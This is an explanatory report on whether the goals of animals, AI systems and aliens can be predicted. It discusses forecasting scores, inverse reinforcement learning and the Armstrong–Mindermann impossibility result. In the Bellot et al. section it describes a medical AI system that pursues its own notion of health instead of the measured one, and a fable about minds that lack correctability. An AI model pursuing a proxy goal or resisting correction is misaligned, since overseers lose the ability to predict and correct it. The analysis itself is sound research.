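# Can the goals of non-human minds be predicted? Methods, limits and track record

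## What it means to predict a mind's goals, and how a prediction is scored

Biologists try to work out what animals want, AI researchers what current and more capable future systems want, and people who think about extraterrestrial life what aliens might want. Some run experiments, while others reason from natural selection, from how developers train an AI system, or from what any intelligent agent would have reason to do. In this report, a goal is an outcome that a mind's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances and that helps predict what the mind does next. The dispute is over whether careful reasoning about such goals does better than an arbitrary guess.

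### The case for scepticism

A sceptic can put the case as three premises and a conclusion.

1. No sample: nobody has a collection of comparable minds in which to count how often each goal turns up.
2. No shared nature: the mind in question lacks our ancestry, our body and our upbringing, so asking "what would I want in its place?" is worthless.
3. No feedback: nobody learns whether the guess was right, so bad guessers never improve and their listeners cannot tell them from good ones.

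Conclusion: an argument about what such a mind wants, however careful, deserves no more trust than a guess.

The premises are strongest together, because a forecaster who lacked only one of these aids could rely on the others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument against putting a number on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can try to convince a doubter with past cases, with a theory from which the probability follows, or with a record of having been right before. For extinction by AI, they find no comparable past cases and no theory, and they deny that a record on other questions carries over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, people would be right not to believe it. Although Narayanan and Kapoor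 are writing about extinction, much of what they object to is guesswork about goals. They mention forecasters who suppose that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

Research supports the premise about feedback. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one that studied errors of judgement and one that studied skilled practitioners. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that the worth of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call for feedback that is immediate and accurate.

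For animals, all three premises fail. The sample is enormous, and a researcher who thinks a rat prefers company to food can offer it both and find out the same day. Animals also share our nature to some degree. We have far more in common with a chimpanzee than with an octopus, but common descent gives us at least some basis for predicting the goals of both.

Scepticism about predicting goals is well founded for extraterrestrials, because there are no known examples to study and no feedback on predictions. Aliens would live under the same physics as us and may have evolved, so one can argue that we share some of our nature with them, but nobody can check how much follows from that.

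Researchers can run an existing AI system thousands of times, change its circumstances and see within minutes whether a prediction held, so a lack of samples or feedback is not a serious objection to predicting its goals. Both objections stand for systems much more capable than any in existence, until someone builds one. People dispute whether either kind of system shares our nature. Developers train language models on human writing, but the training bears little resemblance to a childhood. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the reliability of AI predictions through five well-known older ones, including Stephen Omohundro's paper on the "drives" of AI systems.

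Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which no human has witnessed, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. A good enough theory can therefore substitute for a sample of the event itself, so the sceptic needs a further premise, that no such theory exists for goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would readily accept that premise for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and governance rather than a purely physical system. For people who reason from natural selection or from rationality, it would be the first premise to dispute.

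### What counts as having a goal

Predicting a mind's goals makes sense only if claims about them can be true or false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to say when such a claim is true. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to use physics. The second is to ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

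The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, and it works on chess computers too. Dennett thinks it also works on most mammals, and on birds, fish, spiders and even clams. He thinks a trapper who reasons about what an animal knows and wants to avoid will build better traps.

Attributing a goal to something is justified when it yields predictions that we did not have before. Without this test, we could attribute goals to anything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture hall. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone knew that already. We chose the belief and desire to fit what the lectern does, so they add no predictive power. By this test, the trapper's fox has goals, unlike the lectern.

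An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether the resulting predictions come true is a matter of fact, so goals are less subjective than they may sound. Dennett imagines Martians who can compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't notice that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern, even though their physics is perfect.

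The test applies to any system, "whatever its innards", in the words of Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes a passage in which Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel asked what being a bat is like for the bat, which is a different question that one can leave unanswered and still predict where a bat will hunt.

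Dennett's method is incomplete for unfamiliar minds. His rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For people, he can list these from long acquaintance: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Nobody has such a list for an alien, and people disagree about what should be on the list for an AI system. The intentional stance tells us when a claim about an alien's goals would be correct, but not how to arrive at one. Observing the alien's behaviour is only partly helpful, because several different goals can fit all of it equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

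Dennett's list also distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones, which matters a great deal for prediction. A mind wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another. A woman who is saving money may say that she wants a house, and that she wants the house for comfort, but have no further reason for wanting comfort. Comfort is then her final goal, and the savings are instrumental. The two kinds of goal can produce the same behaviour for years before the behaviour diverges. Once the woman has a house, she may well stop saving, whereas a miser, for whom money is a final goal, would carry on.

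### Coarse and fine questions

How well the intentional stance works depends on how detailed the prediction must be. Dennett concedes that it will not predict a stockbroker's exact trades or the exact words of a politician's speech. But it may still support very confident predictions that are slightly less specific, such as that the broker will avoid utility shares today, or that the politician will break with his party and back the unions. A question is coarse if it asks only which broad class the answer falls in, and fine if it asks for the exact answer.

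Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses chess to show that someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict any of the steps that lead to it. He imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot foresee the moves, and his best guess at the next one would be the same for either player, because he can only look for a good move with his own modest skill. But he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a Kasparov loss would prove him wrong.

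A contributor to *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion thread about the example on the forum LessWrong, objected that coins show the same pattern. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but anybody can predict that close to half of a great many tosses will be heads, and a coin is not trying to do anything. The contributor is right that this pattern is not a sign of a mind. But the forecast about the coins follows from the odds on each toss. The spectator's odds on each chess move are the same for both players, so they cannot be why he expects Kasparov to win. He expects this because of what he knows about Kasparov's skill and what Kasparov is trying to do.

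Yudkowsky did not have to work out what Kasparov wanted, and he says he can predict the result because he knows Kasparov's goal. If Kasparov had privately decided to let a nervous opponent win, he would have used the same skill to lose, and a spectator who knew only the two players' ratings would have confidently predicted the wrong result. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Once Holmes knew the goal, the probability was simple arithmetic, and the detective work was in finding it. For a strange mind, the goal still has to be found, and knowing how competent the mind is isn't enough to find it.

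Questions about goals can be coarse, such as whether an octopus would rather have a crab or an empty shell, or fine, such as exactly how it ranks everything in its tank. Coarse questions are easier to answer correctly, but also easier to answer too vaguely to test. Dennett remarks that when astrologers' predictions come true, the cause is either luck or wording so vague that almost anything would count as a success. "It will pursue its interests" is similarly vague. Nobody can score "this AI system will seek power" either, until someone specifies which actions would count.

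Defining a question precisely enough to score can make the answer less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. The question was answerable because it defined a match as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that, on such a definition, it meant little for policy.

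### Scoring a prediction

To call a method reliable is to say that it beats a baseline, meaning some rule that anyone could follow without insight. The comparison needs a score. The usual one comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to report anything other than what they believed. In its common modern form, for questions with a yes-or-no answer, it is

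Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability stated for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.5² = 0.25, whatever happens. Someone who says 80% and is right eight times in ten collects (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of the eight and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each of the other two. The total is 1.6, and the average is 0.16.

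| Ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 50% each time | 0.25 |
| Says 80%, right eight times | 0.16 |
| Says 100%, right eight times | 0.20 |
| Says 80%, right five times | 0.34 |

The third forecaster knows as much as the second and loses points by overstating it. The fourth would have done better to admit ignorance.

Always saying 50% is a weak baseline, however. In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double today's. The forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and Brier advises anyone who can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy to state the usual frequency. Likewise, if animals of some species choose food over a toy eight times in ten, a person who says "80% food"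 at every trial scores 0.16 on the modern scale without showing any insight into any particular animal.

Partial knowledge also improves a score. Dennett observes that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit. If there are thirty legal moves, spreading the probability evenly over all of them scores 0.97 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, and spreading it evenly over the right six scores 0.83. A forecaster who can't name the move can still beat chance, and we might hope to do roughly as well with an alien's goals.

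The usual frequency often serves as a prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. When there is no agreed sample, the choice of prior can outweigh everything else. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that one might compare to the arrival of human-level AI. The prior for human extinction from that cause by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combined and interpreted the sets. Freitas-Groff takes this result as a non-speculative case for concern, but a sceptic will notice that the highest prior is more than 1,600 times the lowest.

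Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is worth having, but it is easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier himself noted that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 1, provided that they prove accurate.

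Scores are also poor at detecting errors about rare events, and some of the AI outcomes that worry people most would be rare or happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates some tiny risks by a factor of a thousand or more. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which of them is better. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and fewer than a hundred thousand might be enough, though that is still a very long record.

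Predictions about the goals of extraterrestrials can't be scored, because there are no observations to check them against. At best, we can score the same method on minds where we can check the predictions, such as animals and existing AI systems, and then argue that the cases are similar enough for the result to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings, but they do think that a good record of predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results, is evidence about predictions of the next milestone. So even on their view, whether a record carries over depends on how similar the new case is to the old ones.

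## Why behaviour alone leaves goals open

### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and an AI system learns behaviour that earns as high a score as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour assumed to maximise it. They wanted to help machines learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

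Suppose a rat in a T-shaped maze always turns left. To test a candidate reward function, we ask whether the rat could have done better by acting differently. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the condition like this. The observed action a₁ is optimal if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, V(s′) is the total reward the rat can expect from s′ onwards, and the sums run over all next states.

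Too many reward functions fit the behaviour of a rat that turns left in a maze. One gives 1 for the left arm and 0 for the right. Another gives 0 for the left and −1 for the right, which would describe a rat that dislikes the right arm but is indifferent to the left. A function that gives 0 everywhere also fits, because turning left is then as good as anything else. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They propose choosing, from the functions that fit, the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero function, but it is a tie-breaking rule, and a rat that only slightly prefers the left arm would behave in the same way.

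Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them doesn't change how the rat ranks the outcomes. More experiments can remove much of the rest. If we add a third arm to the maze, a rat that likes the left arm will keep going there, while a rat that was only avoiding the right arm may well try the new one. But such experiments work only if the animal is doing the best it can for itself.

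### Mistake or preference?

A chess beginner who keeps losing his queen to the same trap does not want to lose her, but an observer who assumes perfect play has to conclude that he does. Researchers often allow for random slips by assuming that the worse an action is, the less often an agent picks it. But human errors are often systematic rather than random, like the beginner's. To allow for errors of any kind, an observer has to infer both the agent's goal and how the agent pursues it at the same time.

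Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behaviour cannot determine both its goal and how it turns that goal into action. They write π for the agent's policy (what it would do in every situation) and R for its reward function, which represents its goal. A planner p is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

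Several of the resulting pairs are absurd but still fit the behaviour perfectly. Here are those pairs for Kasparov in the earlier example, where he was playing a weaker grandmaster.

| Planner | Goal | Why he plays a winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | To win | It is a good way to win |
| Perfectly inept, always choosing the worst means to the goal | To lose | It is a terrible way to lose |
| Takes whichever action scores highest at once | To make exactly the moves he makes | That move scores 1 and all others 0 |
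| Takes whichever action scores lowest at once | To avoid exactly the moves he makes | That move scores −1 and all others 0 |
| Ignores the goal and plays by rote | None | It is the next move in the routine |

Watching more games would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every position.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the goal", to produce the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more short instructions to produce any of the last three rows,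 so those rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first two rows are about equally simple, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal turns the first row into the second.

Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The proof therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which those few instructions are short. For these languages, Armstrong and Mindermann also tried some variations. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the absurd pairs. Limiting only the goal's complexity also fails, because the rote player's goal is empty, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because "take the highest score" is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the goal to be similarly complex would exclude the last three rows, but Armstrong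 and Mindermann expect other absurd pairs to take their place.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that a sensible account of a person has to say which of her choices are errors and how large each error is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to get such details right, and also classify paying more because of an irrelevant number as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference.

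One can object that similar reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. An absurd alternative has no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people worry about this, because they expect the true laws to be the shortest way of generating the history. Skill and a desire to win might likewise be the shortest way of generating Kasparov's games. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would have to contain the sensible explanation and add something to it.

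I think it is fair to say that the conjecture is the weakest step in the argument.

Even if it is false, the sensible pair has only a slight advantage over its mirror image in the second row. The usual prior based on program length halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. An explanation three bits longer is therefore still one eighth as likely, and no later observation can widen the gap, because both explanations predict the same moves.

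How much this matters depends on why an observer wants to know the goal. The goals in the last three rows have the same fault as the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is, because they don't help predict new behaviour. An observer who has seen forty of Kasparov's games and credits him with the goal of making the moves he makes can't use that goal to predict the forty-first. But describing him as a perfectly inept player who wants to lose gives the same correct predictions as the ordinary description, so anyone who only wants to forecast his next game can use either.

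Anyone who wants to help Kasparov has to choose which goal to attribute to him. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that infer what people want and then provide it. They cite a result that, whatever such a machine does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. The choice also matters to a forecaster if the planner is going to change. If a teacher corrected all of Kasparov's planning errors, the man in the first row would win slightly more often, and the man in the second would start losing every game. Someone predicting the behaviour of an AI system's more capable successor, with the same goal and better planning, faces the same choice.

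In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong concludes that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. Dennett holds that goals are real patterns, but he and Armstrong are mostly asking different questions. Dennett adopts the intentional stance to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to know which preferences someone should satisfy.

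Evidence from inside an agent may help us choose between explanations that fit its actions equally well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely four tens would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. If we could read the procedure in her head, and had correctly identified what its parts represented, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

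### A visitor who misreads us

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they largely agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared human assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. Armstrong has since used a thought experiment to suggest that a mind with different assumptions might never understand us.

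He imagines an alien who studies humans and notices that we speak differently in public than in private, and differently when emotional than when calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, so she assumes our public outbursts are sincere and our calm private remarks are empty convention. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they obey them, which fits the praise better than the mockery.

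Correcting her is difficult because she has learned to ignore calm, private explanations. If we instead shout the explanation in a public square, she notices that we staged the outburst and adds to her theory that such outbursts are no more authentic than the private opinions they convey. This addition is true, but it makes her overall view of us worse.

She could ignore what we say and watch what we do when something is at stake, for instance by trading with us. But she would need to know what we have noticed and what we are able to plan. Humans miss many profitable trades that a cleverer species would spot at once, and without a good account of our limitations she might conclude that we don't care about money. To interpret our choices, she again needs assumptions about which of them are mistakes.

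Armstrong distinguishes two claims. The strong one is that even an ideally rational observer with unlimited time could not learn an alien theory of mind. The weaker one is that a clever, well-equipped observer could not do so in reasonable time. He is unsure how far either holds, and allows that a few key assumptions and a lot of observation might be enough. The story shows how a misreading could survive correction, but nobody can say how often this would happen. The alien in the story might still predict our behaviour very well, knowing exactly when we will flatter a king and when we will laugh at him, and be wrong only about which of the two we mean.

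### Does interpretation require shared rationality?

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how strange a mind could be. His principle of charity holds that to interpret other people's speech, we have to assume they are largely rational and most of their beliefs are true. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* sets out why one might think that a being must be rational to have thoughts at all.

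Beliefs come in groups. We would not say that a woman believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. Similarly, we make sense of a man stepping on the brake by supposing that he wants to stop the car and thinks braking will stop it. If a creature's supposed beliefs, desires and actions became less and less coherent, we would eventually have no reason to say that it believes or wants anything. On this view, a creature can be irrational only by departing from a mostly rational pattern.

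Psychologists have found that people reason badly on some simple tasks. In one, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, and must turn over as few as possible to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is E and 4, but many turn over E and 5. Ludwig argues that the experimenters could identify the mistake only because they assumed the subjects were reasonable people who understood the instructions and were trying to follow them. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised the possibility of people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that this is coherent, because someone who could not draw the simplest conclusions involving a concept would not have that concept.

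In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) considers whether a language could be wholly untranslatable into ours. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot understand Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was really translating Plutonian. We would have only our translation of his claim to be doing so, and we would start to wonder whether we had translated him correctly. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson concluded that we could never have grounds for deciding that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours.

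If Davidson is right, he has an answer to part of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A Kasparov who wants to lose, but is so inept that he fails every time, is far from largely rational, so he is not a second candidate for Kasparov's mind. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this and reply that charity is itself a normative assumption, which we bring to the behaviour rather than find in it. Davidson would say that the assumption is not optional, because without it we would not be describing a mind. That is a real argument, and Davidson was wary of winning by definition. He refused simply to stipulate that whatever we cannot translate is not a language, and said that this conclusion had to be argued for.

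But assuming that Kasparov is rational doesn't rule out the third row of the table. If his goal is to make exactly the moves he makes, he is perfectly rational. Armstrong says that an AI system that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that humans are fully rational, and that it would not be wrong. To exclude this reading, we also have to assume that Kasparov wants the sort of thing that we might want. That is a safe assumption about a human chess player, but whether an alien wants such things is still in dispute.

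Rationality puts few limits on desires. Ludwig gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and so could be led to pay a penny for each swap indefinitely. Consistency rules out such circular preferences but doesn't determine what A is. Ludwig notes that philosophers disagree about whether practical rationality includes assessing one's ultimate ends. If it does not, a mind could share our logic completely and still have final goals that we would find bizarre.

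Armstrong's alien could also obey the principle of charity. She regards humans as mostly rational and credits us with mostly true beliefs about guns, drawers and kings. Davidson could fairly say that her mistake is possible only because she agrees with us about so much, and that this counts against the idea of a mind we could interpret while being wrong about it in every respect. Armstrong only needs an observer to be able to be right about nearly everything and still wrong about which of our statements express what we want.

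The principle applies most clearly to speakers. Davidson argued, controversially, that a creature without language has no thoughts, which would mean that a rat or an octopus could not be interpreted in his sense. We can still predict that the rat will turn left for food. So even if every mind we can interpret shares much of our rationality, some minds whose behaviour we need to predict may not.

### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

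Even an observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it is good at getting it, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much such an observer can predict about an AI system under distribution shift, when the situations in which its behaviour must be predicted differ from those in which it was observed.

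Bellot and colleagues make strong assumptions. They assume the system is competent, meaning it always makes the decision that is best on average according to its internal model of the world. They also assume it is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what each of its possible decisions would lead to in the training environment. The observer can see those consequences too, including how well each outcome serves the system's goal, but can't see the internal model, which also determines what the system expects in situations that never arose in training.

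Their medical example shows why this matters. An AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its goal is to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, affects the outcome. In training, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment 0 cures 40% of all patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the system prefers treatment 1. The question is which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

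In this example, patients fall into five equally common types that neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. The table gives the outcomes that two possible internal models predict once the second drug has fixed everyone's blood pressure.

| Patient type | Level without second drug | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
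| 1 | 1 | Ill | Well | Ill | Well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Ill | Well | Ill |
| 3 | 0 | Ill | Well | Well | Ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Well | Well | Ill |
| Share well | | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With model A, the system predicts 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. With model B, it predicts 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. Both models fit all the training observations. They give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1, and differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed at level 1. An observer therefore cannot tell which model the system has from its steady preference for treatment 1 in training.

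Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for such cases. A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better according to every internal model that fits the evidence. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change fixes some variables at known values z. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

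m · q / (q + u) > (m* · q* + u*) / (q* + u*)

The letters without a star describe training cases in which the system takes decision d. Of these cases, q is the share in which the variables had the values z and the system knew the same about the case as it knows now, and u is the share in which the variables had other values. In the cases that q counts, m is how well the outcome served the goal on average, from 0 to 1. The starred letters are the same quantities for d*. The left-hand side is the lowest value that d could have in the new situation, and the right-hand side is the highest value that d* could have. If the left-hand side is greater, a competent system will not choose d*.

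In the medical example, a patient who gets well counts as 1 and one who stays ill as 0. The system knows nothing about the individual patient, so q and u add up to 1 and the condition shrinks to

m · q + (1 − m*) · q* − 1 > 0

To see whether we can rule out treatment 0, we add the share of patients who were at level 1 and got well on treatment 1 (0.4) to the share who were at level 1 and stayed ill on treatment 0 (0.2), then subtract 1, which gives −0.4. For treatment 1, the same calculation gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are below zero, so we can't rule out either treatment. The evidence still has a little value, since without it both figures would be −1.

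The result changes if the new situation was already common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had been at level 1. Of all patients, 80% were at level 1 and got well on treatment 1, and 50% were at level 1 and stayed ill on treatment 0. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. Even if every patient not seen at level 1 did badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0, more patients would still get well on treatment 1 than on treatment 0. The observer can rule out treatment 0, and since there are only two treatments, the system is strongly predictable.

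Observing the system in several environments that it has correct beliefs about can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

They also relax their assumptions one at a time. If the system's beliefs about training are only roughly right, the two figures in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88 at the amount of error they tested. If the system ignores small differences between options, one decision must beat another by a larger margin before the observer can rule out the worse one.

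The most important assumption here is that the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has come to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If its notion counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the measured notion, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82, so behaviour still gives the observer some information. If nobody knows how the two notions are related, both figures return to −1, and the observer cannot rule anything out.

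## How many goals are possible, and where to start a probability estimate

When the evidence fits several goals equally well, or there is no evidence yet, an estimate of what a mind wants depends heavily on the prior. If asked what an alien wants, most people would reasonably say they don't know, but different people can turn that answer into very different probabilities.

### What "I don't know" implies

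When we have no reason to favour any possibility over the others, the usual rule is to give them all the same probability. This is called the principle of indifference. For an ordinary die, it gives each face a probability of one sixth. But the rule doesn't determine what counts as a possibility. If we list only "six" and "not six", the probability of a six becomes one half.

Few people would make that mistake with a die, because its six faces are obviously alike. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a problem in which no list of possibilities is obviously the right one. He drew an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. He asked how likely it is that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle.

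| How we choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the second point lies between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius | The point is on the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
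| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point is inside a smaller circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Every row applies the principle of indifference correctly, but to something different. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem has a single answer. He reasoned that since Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, the answer should not depend on either, and only the second of the three methods meets that condition. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that imposing the same condition in other ways gives the other two answers. Jaynes had imagined throwing straws at the circle from a distance, which gives 1/2. If we instead throw darts and let each dart mark the middle of a chord, we get 1/4. Answering Bertrand's question requires knowing how the chord is produced.

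Yudkowsky treats this problem humorously in his dialogue *On Fleshling Safety* (2025). Its two characters, Klurl and Trapaucius, are intelligent machines. Long ago, Trapaucius put a simple self-copying chemical on a lifeless planet to see what would evolve. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, the planet had humans with bows and arrows, whom the characters call "fleshlings". He is now returning with Klurl, and he expects the fleshlings to hand over their precious metals and let him change what they want, because he is the reason they exist. Machine parents build their children to accept correction, a trait the characters call korrigibility, and Trapaucius can't imagine a mind without it.

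Klurl suggests that it is sometimes better to say "I don't know", and Trapaucius cheerfully agrees. He says the fleshlings may give him all their metal, or 99.9% of it, or 99.8%, and so on down to 90.1%, or they may give him nothing. That makes 100 degrees of compliance and one refusal. If all 101 outcomes are equally likely, the chance of a refusal is about 1%, so he is surprised that Klurl seems so sure of one.

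Listing the options differently changes the probabilities. The list "they comply or they refuse" puts refusal at 50%. If Trapaucius had listed every tenth of a percentage point from 0 to 100, he would have had 1,001 options, and he would get more than 90% of the metal in only 100 of them. His chance of getting what he wants would fall from 99% to about 10%, even though he has learned nothing about fleshlings.

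Klurl replies that we should spread our uncertainty over the most basic possibilities we can describe. For a fleshling, those are its genes and the wiring of its brain, which determine how it will respond to a demand for metal. His advice rules out the list in the joke, but it doesn't give a unique prior. We could treat all gene sequences as equally likely, or all patterns of wiring, and the two priors may differ because many sequences may produce the same wiring.

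### How strong a selection pressure must be

Trapaucius's better argument, compared with his list, is that natural selection should have made young fleshlings obedient, because those who ignored their parents would walk off cliffs. He has also seen children learning from their parents. Klurl accepts that there is a selection pressure, or what he calls a filter, which makes some goals more likely than others to survive the process that forms a mind. But he doubts that this one is strong enough. Children might listen to their parents out of a mixture of love, imitation and respect, which would also keep them away from cliffs but give them no reason to hand their metal to a stranger in a spaceship.

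We can put this as a sum. Suppose exactly one of several hypotheses is true, and that, after we have considered the selection pressures, our favourite is k times as likely as each of N equally likely rivals. Its probability is then

k / (k + N)

| How much likelier than each rival (k) | Number of rivals (N) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 50% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | About 1% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 50% |
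| A trillion times | 10 | 99.999999999% |

Klurl uses the second and fourth cases. A hypothesis can be ten times as likely as each of its rivals and still very probably be false, if there are many rivals. For a hypothesis to be 90% likely, the ratio of its probability to each rival's has to be nine times the number of rivals.

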